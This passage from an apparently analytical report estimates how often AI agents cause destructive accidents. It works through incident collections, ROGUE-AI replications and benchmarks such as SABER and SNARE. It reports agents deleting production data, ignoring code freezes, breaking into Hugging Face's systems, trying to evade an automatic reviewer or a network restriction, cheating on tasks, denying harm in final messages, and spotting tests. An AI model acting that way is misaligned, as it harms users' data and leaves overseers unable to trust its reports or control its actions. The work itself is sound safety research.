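The 60 percent also doesn't mean that most agent failures are severe, because people are more likely to write a complaint after losing three weeks of work than after undoing an unwanted edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause 10,000 minor failures and 100 severe ones, and that users report 1 percent of the minor failures and half of the severe ones. The public record would then contain 100 minor and 50 severe cases, so a third of the complaints would be severe even though only about 1 percent of the failures were. The researchers also removed bugs that had no operational impact, which raises the share of severe cases further.

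### Missing denominators and rising totals

To calculate an error rate, we need to know how much the agents were used, and neither collection includes that figure. The 547 failures are about 3 percent of the issues examined, but this is not the agents' error rate, because issues are complaints and successful sessions seldom produce them.

A rising total is hard to interpret without a denominator. The number of public reports in a year is *R = E × a × m × p*. The first three factors are exposure, attempts and missed checks, as in the earlier formula, and *p* is the share of completed destructive actions that somebody reports and a collector finds. Wang and colleagues count 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, roughly a sixfold rise. If agents did three times as much work and each mishap was twice as likely to become public, reports would increase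 sixfold with no change in the agents' error rate or the checks. If agents did ten times as much work and each mishap was still twice as likely to become public, a sixfold rise would mean that *a × m* had fallen by 70 percent.

Press attention plausibly raises *p*, because each well-known case makes the next one easier to recognize as news. It can also add false cases. Tom's Hardware introduced the Swedish story as "another case" and listed earlier deletions by agents, which makes the disputed claim look more credible than its sources justify.

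Duplicate reports also inflate totals unless the collector merges them. Almost a fifth of the registry's candidates were repeats. But merging turns a campaign with thousands of victims into one record, the same as a single deleted folder, so multiplying the number of records by an average loss doesn't give the total damage. Early and late reports of the same event may also disagree, as those about PocketOS did.

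In some fields, researchers use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events both missed. If one list has 200 events, an independent second list has 150, and 100 appear on both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 100, or 300. The method fails for these incident lists because they are not independent. Famous cases appear on all of them and obscure ones on none, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that their duplicates cannot show how many events never became public.

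Aviation has the same problem with voluntary reports. NASA merges several reports of one event in its Aviation Safety Reporting System and warns that the totals cannot show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Such reports can still reveal hazards that nobody was testing for. Kumar and colleagues used the registry this way to examine InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker plants an instruction, so a good score is no evidence that an agent will avoid accidents.

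Totals are also more informative for very large events. The deletion of a folder may never become public, but an accident that killed more than 50 people almost certainly would, though investigators might overlook an agent's part in it. No report has linked an agent to such an accident, which is fairly good evidence that agents have caused few or none so far. It is weaker evidence about next year, when agents may have access to other systems.

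### The data that vendors could publish

The companies that run agents could supply much of the missing data, because the harness handles every tool call and can record it. To measure exposure, they could publish the number of sessions and tool calls, broken down by permission mode and type of tool. They would also need to count the attempted actions that a person or a classifier stopped. Including the model version with each figure would keep readers from mistaking a change of model for a change in how people use agents.

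A log records that an agent deleted a folder but not whether the user wanted it deleted. To find out, vendors would have to draw a random sample of destructive calls and ask the users, or have reviewers read the sessions. The sample would have to include calls that the automatic checks marked harmless, or it would leave out every case the checks miss. It would also have to be large, because estimating a rate to within roughly 20 percent takes about 100 unwanted deletions. If one occurs in every 10,000 sessions, finding 100 takes about a million sessions.

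Agent vendors often can't see whether a user recovered deleted data. Railway knew the outcome in the PocketOS case, and AWS knew it in the DataTalks.Club case, but the agent vendors couldn't see either recovery directly. Measuring unrecoverable loss would therefore also require data from hosting companies and a way to match a deletion in one company's log to a restoration in another's.

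## Identifying why agents take destructive actions

Even a complete log shows only which command an agent ran. Two agents can run the same deletion for different reasons. One may have mistaken production for staging, while the other may have lost the instruction to leave the data alone when its context was compacted. A clearer label on the production database would help only the first agent.

### Seven causes and their remedies

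The table separates seven causes of accidents by what would have prevented them. Its examples come from Anthropic's incident log, the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and cases described earlier. The loop example comes from the agent code that Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *When Agents Do Not Stop*.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | The agent understands the goal but takes a step the user did not authorize | Asked to "clean up old branches", an agent orders the deletion of branches on a remote server | Credentials that cover only the task, and a question to the user before the agent goes further |
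| Wrong-target error | The agent applies a permitted kind of action to the wrong object | Told to "cancel my job", an agent picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to someone else | Separate credentials for production, and a display of exactly what the action will affect |
| Authority without a confirmation step | The agent does roughly what the user asked, but nothing stops a costly step that a person would normally have to approve | Asked to set up a small dataset, an agent orders a database costing $375 a month | Confirmation or a spending limit |
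| Disregard of an explicit rule | The rule is in the agent's context, and the agent breaks it | An agent changes a database during a code freeze | A lock outside the model that enforces the rule |
| Instruction lost in compaction | The summary of a long session omits the rule | A mail assistant that may only suggest deletions starts deleting | Storage of rules apart from the summary |
| Recovery that enlarges the damage | The agent tries to repair an error with a more drastic action | An agent corrupts a settings file, then deletes it along with all the access tokens it held | A saved copy before any repair, and a halt when a repair fails |
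| Loop with no stopping condition | Each failure triggers another attempt, and nothing limits the attempts | A program asks the model for a new plan whenever it can't read the last one | A cap on steps, time or spending that covers the whole loop |

Two of Anthropic's four reasons for dangerous actions, overeager behavior and honest mistakes, are kinds of accident. They differ in what the agent believed. An overeager agent knows what it is acting on, while a mistaken one might think a shared resource is its own. One incident can involve both. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, and it may also have believed the volume belonged to staging. Anyone who compiles incidents and gives each only one label needs a rule for such cases, and the totals will depend partly on that rule.

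When an agent breaks a user's instruction, the user can't tell from the action alone whether the agent disregarded the instruction or lost it. The text that the model received just before the action can settle this, because a lost instruction won't be there. However, *Governance Decay* (2026) describes research on long conversations in which an instruction that is still in the text can lose influence as the conversation grows. Repeating the instruction may help in that case, but a better summary of the conversation won't, because the instruction is already in the text.

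### How compaction removes a rule

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review a mailbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the session passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorize any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterward in 30.

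The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because compaction can also change the task. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the repeated rule contradicted what the agent now took to be its task.

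The researchers' remedy is a separate program that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to each summary. It preserved more than 90 percent of constraints in their three main test settings, while ordinary compaction preserved 17 percent on average.

More capable models lose rules too, though at very different rates. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted 0.5 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one. Across the models, about 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth.

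Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 37 percent of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that models keep the information needed to continue the work. An agent can also recover many requirements by rereading its own files, whereas an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation. The rules most relevant to accidents are therefore among the most likely to be lost.

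Agents sometimes break a rule even when it is in their context. In the programming runs where agents cheated, they began cheating before their context was first compacted, when it still contained all three rules.

### Loops that nothing stops

Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles in which a model's answer, a tool's error or another agent's message can keep triggering costly calls. In 47 projects, they confirmed 68 such cycles without an effective limit. One program keeps requesting a plan from the model until it can parse the answer, and discards the errors that would reveal the problem. In an assistant published by the chip company Nvidia, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a demand for "a real output" to the text it sends the model and tries again. That text grows with each attempt, so each call costs more.

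The expected harm in 65 of the 68 cases is a large bill and an overloaded model service. These cases are flaws in code, and the study does not show how often they have led to losses. The search also misses agents that make no progress for reasons that do not appear in the code.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting the number of steps, for example to 50 per task, and checking for repeated identical calls and for a lack of progress. An agent that rewords its request each time would pass the check for identical calls. Hou and colleagues add that a limit must cover the whole cycle. If an agent may take ten turns but an outer program restarts it after every failed evaluation, the count resets each time and the loop can continue forever.

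### How ROGUE-AI tests a suspected cause

Many accidents have several plausible causes, and the agent's explanation isn't enough to tell which is right. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University (a different Wang from the compaction study's) built ROGUE-AI, a system that recreates reported incidents offline to test the cause given in each report.

They treat a report as a causal claim. An agent has a task in some environment, the environment contains a hazard, and the agent takes an action that causes harm. The claim is correct for a given model if the harm is more likely with the hazard than without it, so that the following difference is positive:

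**effect of the hazard = Pr(harm | do(hazard)) − Pr(harm | do(no hazard))**

Here Pr means probability, and "do" means that the experimenter inserts or removes the hazard. Merely comparing incidents with and without the hazard could mislead, because they might differ in other ways.

To estimate the effect, the researchers build two copies of the environment, an incident copy and a matched control. The control lacks only the hazard and keeps whatever makes the harmful action attractive. Before testing any model, they run a deliberately reckless script in both copies. The script must cause the harm in the incident copy, which shows that harm is possible there, and must not cause it in the control. A program also checks the two copies for other differences.

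After each session, code checks the files, database rows, payments or sent messages for harm, without using the agent's own report. This matters because Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models tested, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Starting from 253 reports, AI agents did most of the work of building 108 replications of 96 incidents, and a model from another vendor reviewed each build. Wang and colleagues tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They usually ran each model three times on each version of a replication. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions and in at most 1 percent of control sessions. Sixty of the replications include an attacker. In the other 48, the models caused harm in 20 to 31 percent of incident sessions.

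Every incident session contains a hazard that has already led to an incident somewhere, so these figures are not accident rates for ordinary use. To calculate the rate of destructive attempts in the report's formula, a forecaster would also need to know how often agents meet such hazards at work.

ROGUE-AI's headline figure, that it reproduced the harm in 89 percent of its 108 replications, combines three sets of results. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 replications, or 53 percent. Older or weaker models caused the harm in another 23. A further 16 reproduced it after the researchers revised them, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail.

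Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make the 23 mistakes that only other models repeated. For most of these mistakes, that conclusion is too strong, because a model that did no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true rate of up to about 20 percent. The evidence is better where they ran more sessions. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 reruns of a mailbox accident caused by compaction, so its rate in that setting is probably below about 11 percent.

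### The Replit accident, rebuilt

In the Replit replication, the agent's instructions declare a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demonstration application is broken. Running the project's tests is a normal way to check a repair, but these tests use the live site's database and erase 1,206 records when they recreate its table of executives. An agent could learn from the project's introductory file that testing and production share a database. In the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

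The models erased the production records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in 60 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-sol erased nothing in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erased the records in one of three. Most of the deletions therefore seem to have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

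The result supports the view that a shared database can make a routine step disastrous. It also suggests another explanation for an accident that the press presented as disobedience. An agent that runs tests during a freeze may think it is changing nothing because it is mistaken about which database the tests affect. In that case, a sterner order would do little good, but a separate test database would remove the danger.

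The replication shows only that the shared database could have caused the loss in this way, not what Lemkin's agent actually did. SaaStr reported destructive commands after empty query results but didn't mention tests, so the researchers had to supply the mechanism themselves.

### The causes behind real losses

Wang and colleagues also labeled the causes of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, 62 of them without an attacker. The most common cause was a wrong target (23 cases), followed by what they call unchecked authority, meaning authority without a confirmation step (21). In another 10, the agent left the scope of its task, and in 7 it disregarded an explicit rule. Only 2 of all 199 incidents were recovery attempts that made matters worse. The labels have no category for loops or for instructions lost in compaction, so the figures can't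 show how common those causes are.

The order of the two leading causes is uncertain. When another model labeled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, its labels matched the first ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the cause. The finding that few cases involved an attacker is therefore more reliable. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that security researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 cases of real harm. A defense that searches for planted instructions would have found nothing to block in most of those 72 cases.

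Requiring confirmation addresses unchecked authority more directly. In replications where a simulated user had to approve consequential actions, none of the five models caused harm in its 27 sessions. But the simulated user approved only what the task required and never grew tired, so the result shows what confirmation can achieve under ideal conditions.

### Why naming the hazard helps

Most of the 108 replications show that a hazard matters, but not why the agent failed to avoid it. To find out, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most often and changed one element at a time. They placed notes after every tool output, where the agent would read them before its next action.

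| Change to the incident session | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
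| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The neutral note rules out the possibility that any interruption makes an agent more careful. In the Replit case, the full warning was that the tests would delete the production database. The full warning worked better than the bare fact, so at least some agents seem to have had the relevant information without working out what it implied. Transcripts from two of the models also suggest this. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already read an output that revealed the hazard, but no agent named the hazard before acting in any of the 164.

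The researchers then returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again several times with one thing changed. In 63 sessions, harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it. In 53, some of them the same sessions, a warning reduced harm by at least half whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had not noticed the hazard. In another 42, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model usually repeated the harmful step even with a warning directly before it. Better information would not have stopped those accidents, so preventing them requires a barrier outside the model.

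People can only write warnings about hazards they know of, and in most accidents nobody knew of the hazard. Zhong and colleagues partly address this with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes provisionally and shows the agent what each command altered. They tested it on 11 tasks where a routine command, such as one that formats code, had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

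In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, a script that published a program also deleted the program's source code. The user could still reject those changes before they became final. But YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it would not have held back the request that deleted PocketOS's remote database.

### Faults in the model, the harness and the user's review

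An accident usually needs more than a bad choice by the model. Zhong and colleagues recorded every contributing cause in their 290 reports. The model contributed to 168 (58 percent), the harness to 218 (75 percent) and the user's review to 105 (36 percent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because many reports involve two or three of these causes.

Among failures attributed to the model, the largest group was wrong actions, with 130 reports. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is the shell's abbreviation for that folder. In another 56 reports, the model did not follow instructions. It ignored them in 38 and had lost them through compaction in 28, with some reports involving both.

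The harness's faults include 77 cases in which a shell command got around a restriction on the harness's own file tools, and 52 in which a filter checked a command's wording instead of its effect. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without review. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

The collection includes 83 reports of weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone, and these probably concern a faulty guardrail more often than a poor decision by the model. The harness's lead over the model therefore does not show that harnesses cause more accidents. Separating harness failures from model failures is more useful for deciding which factor in the formula a remedy will change. A better model lowers the rate of destructive attempts, while a better filter or a clearer approval request lowers the share of attempts that the checks miss.

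### Are these just permission errors?

Amazon's reply to the report about Kiro suggests an objection to this line of research. If an engineer gives a program too much access and it deletes something, the fault is an ordinary permission error, and a script could have done the same thing. On this view, we can learn about access control from agent accidents, but not about AI.

ROGUE-AI gives the objection some support. Removing the hazard almost eliminated the harm. Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2 percent. A company may therefore prevent more accidents by separating its databases than by switching between current models.

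But unlike a script, the agents did not do the same thing every time they ran in the same environment. In one replication, GPT-5.6-luna edited a wiki without approval in 12 of 30 runs. Models also differed from one another when the environment stayed fixed. In the eight replications about disregard of an explicit rule, the two OpenAI models never caused harm, while the other three did so in 23 to 30 percent of sessions. Permissions alone are even less able to explain the warning experiment, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the same access but almost stopped causing harm when it read text that explicitly mentioned the danger.

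The 2 percent figure also understates how much the model matters. It measures differences in the models' average harm rates, and two models can have the same average even if one does better on some hazards and worse on others. All five models were in current use, and adding the older, weaker ones that repeated another 23 incidents would probably have raised the figure.

An agent's permissions determine what it can destroy, and the model's choices affect how often it does. Wang and colleagues did not test human engineers in the same replications, so the experiments can't show whether people would make these mistakes less often.

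## Measuring whether newer models act destructively less often

If the model's choices affect how often an agent destroys something, better training should lower that rate. Developers report large improvements. On one of Anthropic's tests, the failure rate reportedly fell from 25 percent to less than 1 percent over three models. But outside researchers who tested one of those models found harm in more than half of the runs they counted. Both results can be right because a failure rate depends on the test situations as well as the model.

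### How the tests work

Destructive actions are rare in everyday work, so researchers create situations that invite them.

| Kind of test | What the agent faces | What counts as a failure | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated production system | A mock-up of a live system and a chance to damage it | The agent takes the damaging step | Hazards the designers didn't think of |
| Continued transcript | A real session, cut off shortly before a destructive act | The new model goes on to act destructively | How often the new model would have reached that point by itself |
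| Harmless task with a temptation | An ordinary request and an out-of-scope shortcut | The agent does something the user did not authorize, even if it also finishes the task | How often such temptations occur in real work |

Ordinary tests of ability miss many of these failures because the agent completes its task. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to move an old database to a new layout. Four combinations of agent and model each opened a settings file and copied the production login details into files on disk. A test that checked only whether the migration worked would have recorded four successes.

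Researchers therefore look at what the agent did and at the state of the system afterward. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares each command with a list of harmful patterns and checks for changes to files, data and permissions. A language model then looks for harm these checks missed, but it cannot overrule a check that has flagged harm. Qu and colleagues compare the files before and after each run. This reveals deletions the agent fails to report, but it misses effects outside the recorded system, such as data sent over a network.

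### Anthropic's results up to Opus 4.8

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates for three models on the company's destructive-production test: 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. These figures are second-hand, so a copying error is possible.

The same summary reports a smaller improvement on continued transcripts. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 percent of these cases, depending on the setup, and Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48 percent. The newer model's rate was therefore about half the older one's, compared with about a tenth on the first test.

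The two results are compatible. An agent has to reach the brink of a destructive act and then go ahead with it, so the probability is a product:

**Pr(destructive act) = Pr(brink) × Pr(act, given the brink)**

A continued transcript measures only the last term, which is how often a model goes ahead with a destructive action once it has come close to one. If both tests covered the same kind of work, which is doubtful, these figures would mean that Mythos Preview came close about a fifth as often as Opus 4.6 and, once there, went ahead about half as often. Most of the improvement would then come from avoiding dangerous situations early, and a session that had already gone wrong would still be risky.

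The choice of transcripts could also exaggerate the improvement. A session that ended badly contains whatever misled the model that ran it, and a different model may have different weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that any bias in its score for reckless tool use would probably come from such sessions.

Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell significantly in Opus 4.8 compared with the two previous Opus models. The main evidence is an automated audit of about 2,600 sessions per model. An investigator model plays the user and can invent tools and their results, or connect the agent to a real but isolated computer. A judge model then scores the agent's behavior on a scale with a maximum of 10. Reckless tool use means consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. The score combines how often these actions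 happened with how bad they were, so it can't be converted into a percentage of sessions.

The Opus 4.8 card has no section on the destructive-production test. The sequence from 25.0 to 0.8 percent therefore ends with Mythos Preview, and a forecaster should not assume it continues through Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 on computer tasks that were deliberately impossible, such as labeling a GitHub issue that didn't exist. The agent should report the problem, but an overeager one might create an issue and label that. Opus 4.8 used workarounds like this less often than any earlier Claude model, whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged such initiative. The test is relevant to accidents like the one at PocketOS, which began with a failed login, because it measures whether an agent stops when it is stuck. However, creating an issue doesn't destroy anything.

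Milder problems continued in real use. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it deleted files when it was debatable whether the task required it. Anthropic also monitored most of its internal use of the model and found the worst incidents less concerning than those with Mythos Preview. But the company points out that its staff had used Opus 4.8 less before release, so they would expect to see fewer extreme events even if the two models were equally safe.

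### OpenAI's comparison of two models

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

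OpenAI says that Sol ran without the released product's safeguards, but doesn't make clear whether Astra did too. A result of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

Sol's behavior also depends heavily on the situation. Its rate was 48 percent in OpenAI's test, but in the ROGUE-AI replications described earlier, it never caused harm in the tasks about disregarding an explicit rule. OpenAI's test adds a task that may be impossible to complete within the rules, and that pressure may explain the difference.

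OpenAI tested both models on web browsing and office work and found Astra "significantly less likely" than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or making unauthorized transactions. It repeats this finding in Astra's system card. The finding gives the direction of the change but not a number for the calculation.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports on a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. Astra triggered about half as many high-severity warnings as Sol. Astra never tried to get around the automatic reviewer of its actions, whereas Sol tried in 5 percent of cases. The warnings cover misaligned behavior in general, so the number of destructive actions may have fallen by more than half or by less.

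Sol may also be a weak baseline. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, writes that OpenAI's card described Sol as "more permissively agentic" than the model before it, and mentions a user whose production tables Sol had cleared. If Sol was more prone to destructive actions than its predecessor, part of Astra's improvement only reversed that increase. A forecaster who compares only the two latest models would mistake this for steady progress.

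These results also don't show how the two companies' models rank against each other, because each company designed its own tests. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute compared models from several developers with a shared tool called Petri, but none of the six measures Anthropic reports from that comparison covers destructive actions separately.

### SABER: high rates for 13 models

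Hu and colleagues built 716 tasks in small software projects. In 289 of them, an attacker has hidden instructions in the project. The other 427 are closer to accidents. In 186 tasks, the user's request is harmless but the agent can choose a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 241, the request sounds reasonable, but a comment, a settings file or other evidence in the project shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

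The table gives the share of counted runs in which some of the 13 models caused harm.

| Model | All tasks | Risky shortcut | Overlooked warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 78.6% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 77.3% | 67.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 73.4% | 64.0% | 85.0% |
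| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4% | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6% | 74.8% | 90.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77.0% | 73.1% | 85.6% |
| GLM-5 | 71.0% | 66.3% | 83.4% |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of the 13, partly because it resisted the planted instructions better than the others. On the accident-like tasks, its rate was only slightly lower than GPT-5.4's.

The largest Qwen3.5 model, which has about 44 times as many parameters as the smallest, took fewer risky shortcuts but was no better at heeding warnings. Among newer versions, GLM-5 did better than GLM-4.7, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than DeepSeek-V3.

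One reason for DeepSeek's increase may be that the newer model was more competent, since an agent that gets further with a task has more chances to do damage. Hu and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent did no harm but either failed at the task or refused even though a safe method existed. These made up 26 percent of DeepSeek-V3's runs and 14 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

Leaving out those runs also raises the percentages. Opus 4.6 caused harm in about 47 percent of all its runs, compared with 54.7 percent of the runs that counted. The harms include leaked information, weakened access controls and unwanted network connections, so even the lower figure isn't a rate of data loss.

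### The same tasks with a newer model

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later reran most of SABER's tasks and found errors in its scoring program. For example, the program had counted writing a script as running it, and deleting expired database rows as destroying the database. With the errors corrected, GLM-5.3-Flash, a later GLM model, caused harm in 19.7 percent of tasks. The original scoring would have given 22.9 percent, so the correction accounts for little of the difference from the earlier models.

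GLM-5 caused harm in about 63 percent of all its runs in the original study, compared with 19.7 percent for the newer GLM model. Some of that drop probably comes from other differences between the studies, since Wu and colleagues used only the 682 tasks that need nothing but a shell, and ran them separately. Both teams tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which caused harm in about 69 percent of all its runs in the first study and 52.7 percent in the second, so such differences can lower the rate by some 16 points. The GLM rate fell by more than 40 points, so the newer model itself was probably much safer on these tasks.

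This result limits what SABER can show about current models. Every model in the original study caused harm in more than 54 percent of counted runs, but GLM-5.3-Flash's rate was far lower. Some of its failures were still destructive, as it caused harm in 27.3 percent of the tasks designed around data destruction and in 14.9 percent of those about destroying files.

GLM-5.3-Flash did far worse when the hazard was hidden. Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks, based on Zhong and colleagues' earlier tests, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 71.6 percent of these tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 91.2 percent. In 24 of them, the tool was a compiled program whose source code the researchers had removed, so the agent had no practical way to see the danger and better judgment couldn't have helped much.

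### SNARE: how the harness changes the rate

Qu and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses, including Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands. They ran each of the 20 combinations 500 times on harmless requests that offered some way to overstep. The agents overstepped in 19.51 percent of the 10,000 runs.

The researchers call this an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can provoke the behavior, and warn that it does not describe ordinary work. They altered each scenario to add pressure and gave extra runs to the types of scenario that had provoked the behavior most. Their scoring counts reading a file marked as sensitive, as well as creating or deleting any file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. An earlier benchmark of overeager agents from the same group was less forceful and used fixed scenarios. On the 12 combinations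 that both studies covered, the average rate more than doubled, from 9.76 percent in the earlier benchmark to 22.07 percent in SNARE. Most of the agents were similar, though a few model versions differed.

The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Of the variation that the researchers' statistical analysis explained, the harness accounted for 56 percent, the model for 21 percent, and the particular pairing of the two for 23 percent. GLM-5 overstepped in 8.0 percent of runs in Claude Code but in 57.2 percent in OpenHands. If a company changes its model and harness at the same time, it can't assume the new model caused any improvement that follows.

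SNARE cannot show whether newer models are safer, because it includes only one model from each developer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) looks at reliability more generally and finds that it has lagged behind capability. A higher capability score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become less accident-prone.

### Why the results disagree

Several of these tests included Opus 4.6, so its results show the disagreement most clearly. It failed 8.2 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulated production systems, 40 to 48 percent on continued transcripts and 60 to 63 percent on SABER's accident-like tasks. A change of model can't explain this range. The tests differ in how likely their scenarios are to prompt a mistake, which runs they exclude and what they count as harm.

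Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because a developer can train a model to avoid the behavior its tests measure. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, all the most severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions, before Anthropic's most effective training interventions. In one case, someone asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped everyone's despite specific warnings to be careful. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

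Anthropic's experience also suggests that training matters more than capability. Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview but broadly similar on the company's main measures of misaligned behavior. Anthropic also found that training exercises in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7, and removed them for Opus 4.8. The change also made Opus 4.8 a worse negotiator in a simulated retail business. Training a later model to be more persistent could similarly make it less cautious.

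Targeted training may teach a model to avoid only the hazards its developer thought of. Anthropic says its evaluations don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. This makes it less likely that the model has memorized the right answers, but the test designers may still imagine the same kinds of accident as the people who design the training. The results from both companies are consistent with this concern. Mythos Preview's failure rate fell tenfold in simulated production systems but only by half on real transcripts. Astra's failure rate fell to zero in the test built after the Hugging Face incident, while its warnings fell by half in the simulation based on staff tasks. The tests measure different things, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

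Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to judge how likely sessions were to be synthetic, the model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones but had more trouble with sessions that continued real work in a coding sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for Opus 4.7.

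The model may recognize a test without acting differently in it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, the model's behavior changed only modestly. Test awareness also does little to explain why outside researchers find higher rates, since the model can probably recognize their artificial projects too. It is mainly a reason to suspect that all the simulated tests, including the developers' own, understate the rate of destructive actions in real use.

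### What to assume about the rate per opportunity

The evidence indicates that recent frontier models act destructively less often than earlier ones in similar situations. Mythos Preview's results on continued transcripts suggest that the rate fell by about half from Opus 4.6, and the number of warnings for Astra suggests something similar for OpenAI. A tenfold decline is plausible for hazards that resemble the developer's tests, but forecasters should not apply it to unfamiliar ones. Most of this evidence comes from the developers, but the outside result for GLM-5.3-Flash also points to a large improvement, at least where the agent can see the danger.

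Like the ROGUE-AI results, these failure rates apply only once an agent meets a hazard, so the rate of destructive attempts, *a*, also depends on how many hazards a session contains. If the failure rate halves but agents take on longer tasks with twice as many hazards, *a* stays about the same.

Rates from real use also need careful conversion. Anthropic saw Opus 4.8 try to bypass a restriction on its internet access in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single responses from the model). If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent and the attempts were spread evenly, about 2 percent of sessions with 200 completions would include one. This figure can't stand in for *a* either, because Anthropic saw these attempts during evaluations and bypassing a network restriction is not the same as destroying data.

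Even at the lowest failure rate, 0.8 percent per hazard, an agent that met 100 independent hazards would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one destructive attempt. Copies of the same model would probably not fail independently, because a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead others. The test scores also don't measure how much damage each failure would do.

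## Assessing how greater capability changes the possible damage

A model that fails less often can still do more damage if its failures are larger. If the error rate halves and the average loss per error triples, expected damage rises by half. Only the largest losses count as catastrophic accidents. In the formula *N = E × a × m × u × s*, halving *a*, the rate of destructive attempts, leaves *N* unchanged if *s*, the share of losses above the severity threshold, doubles.

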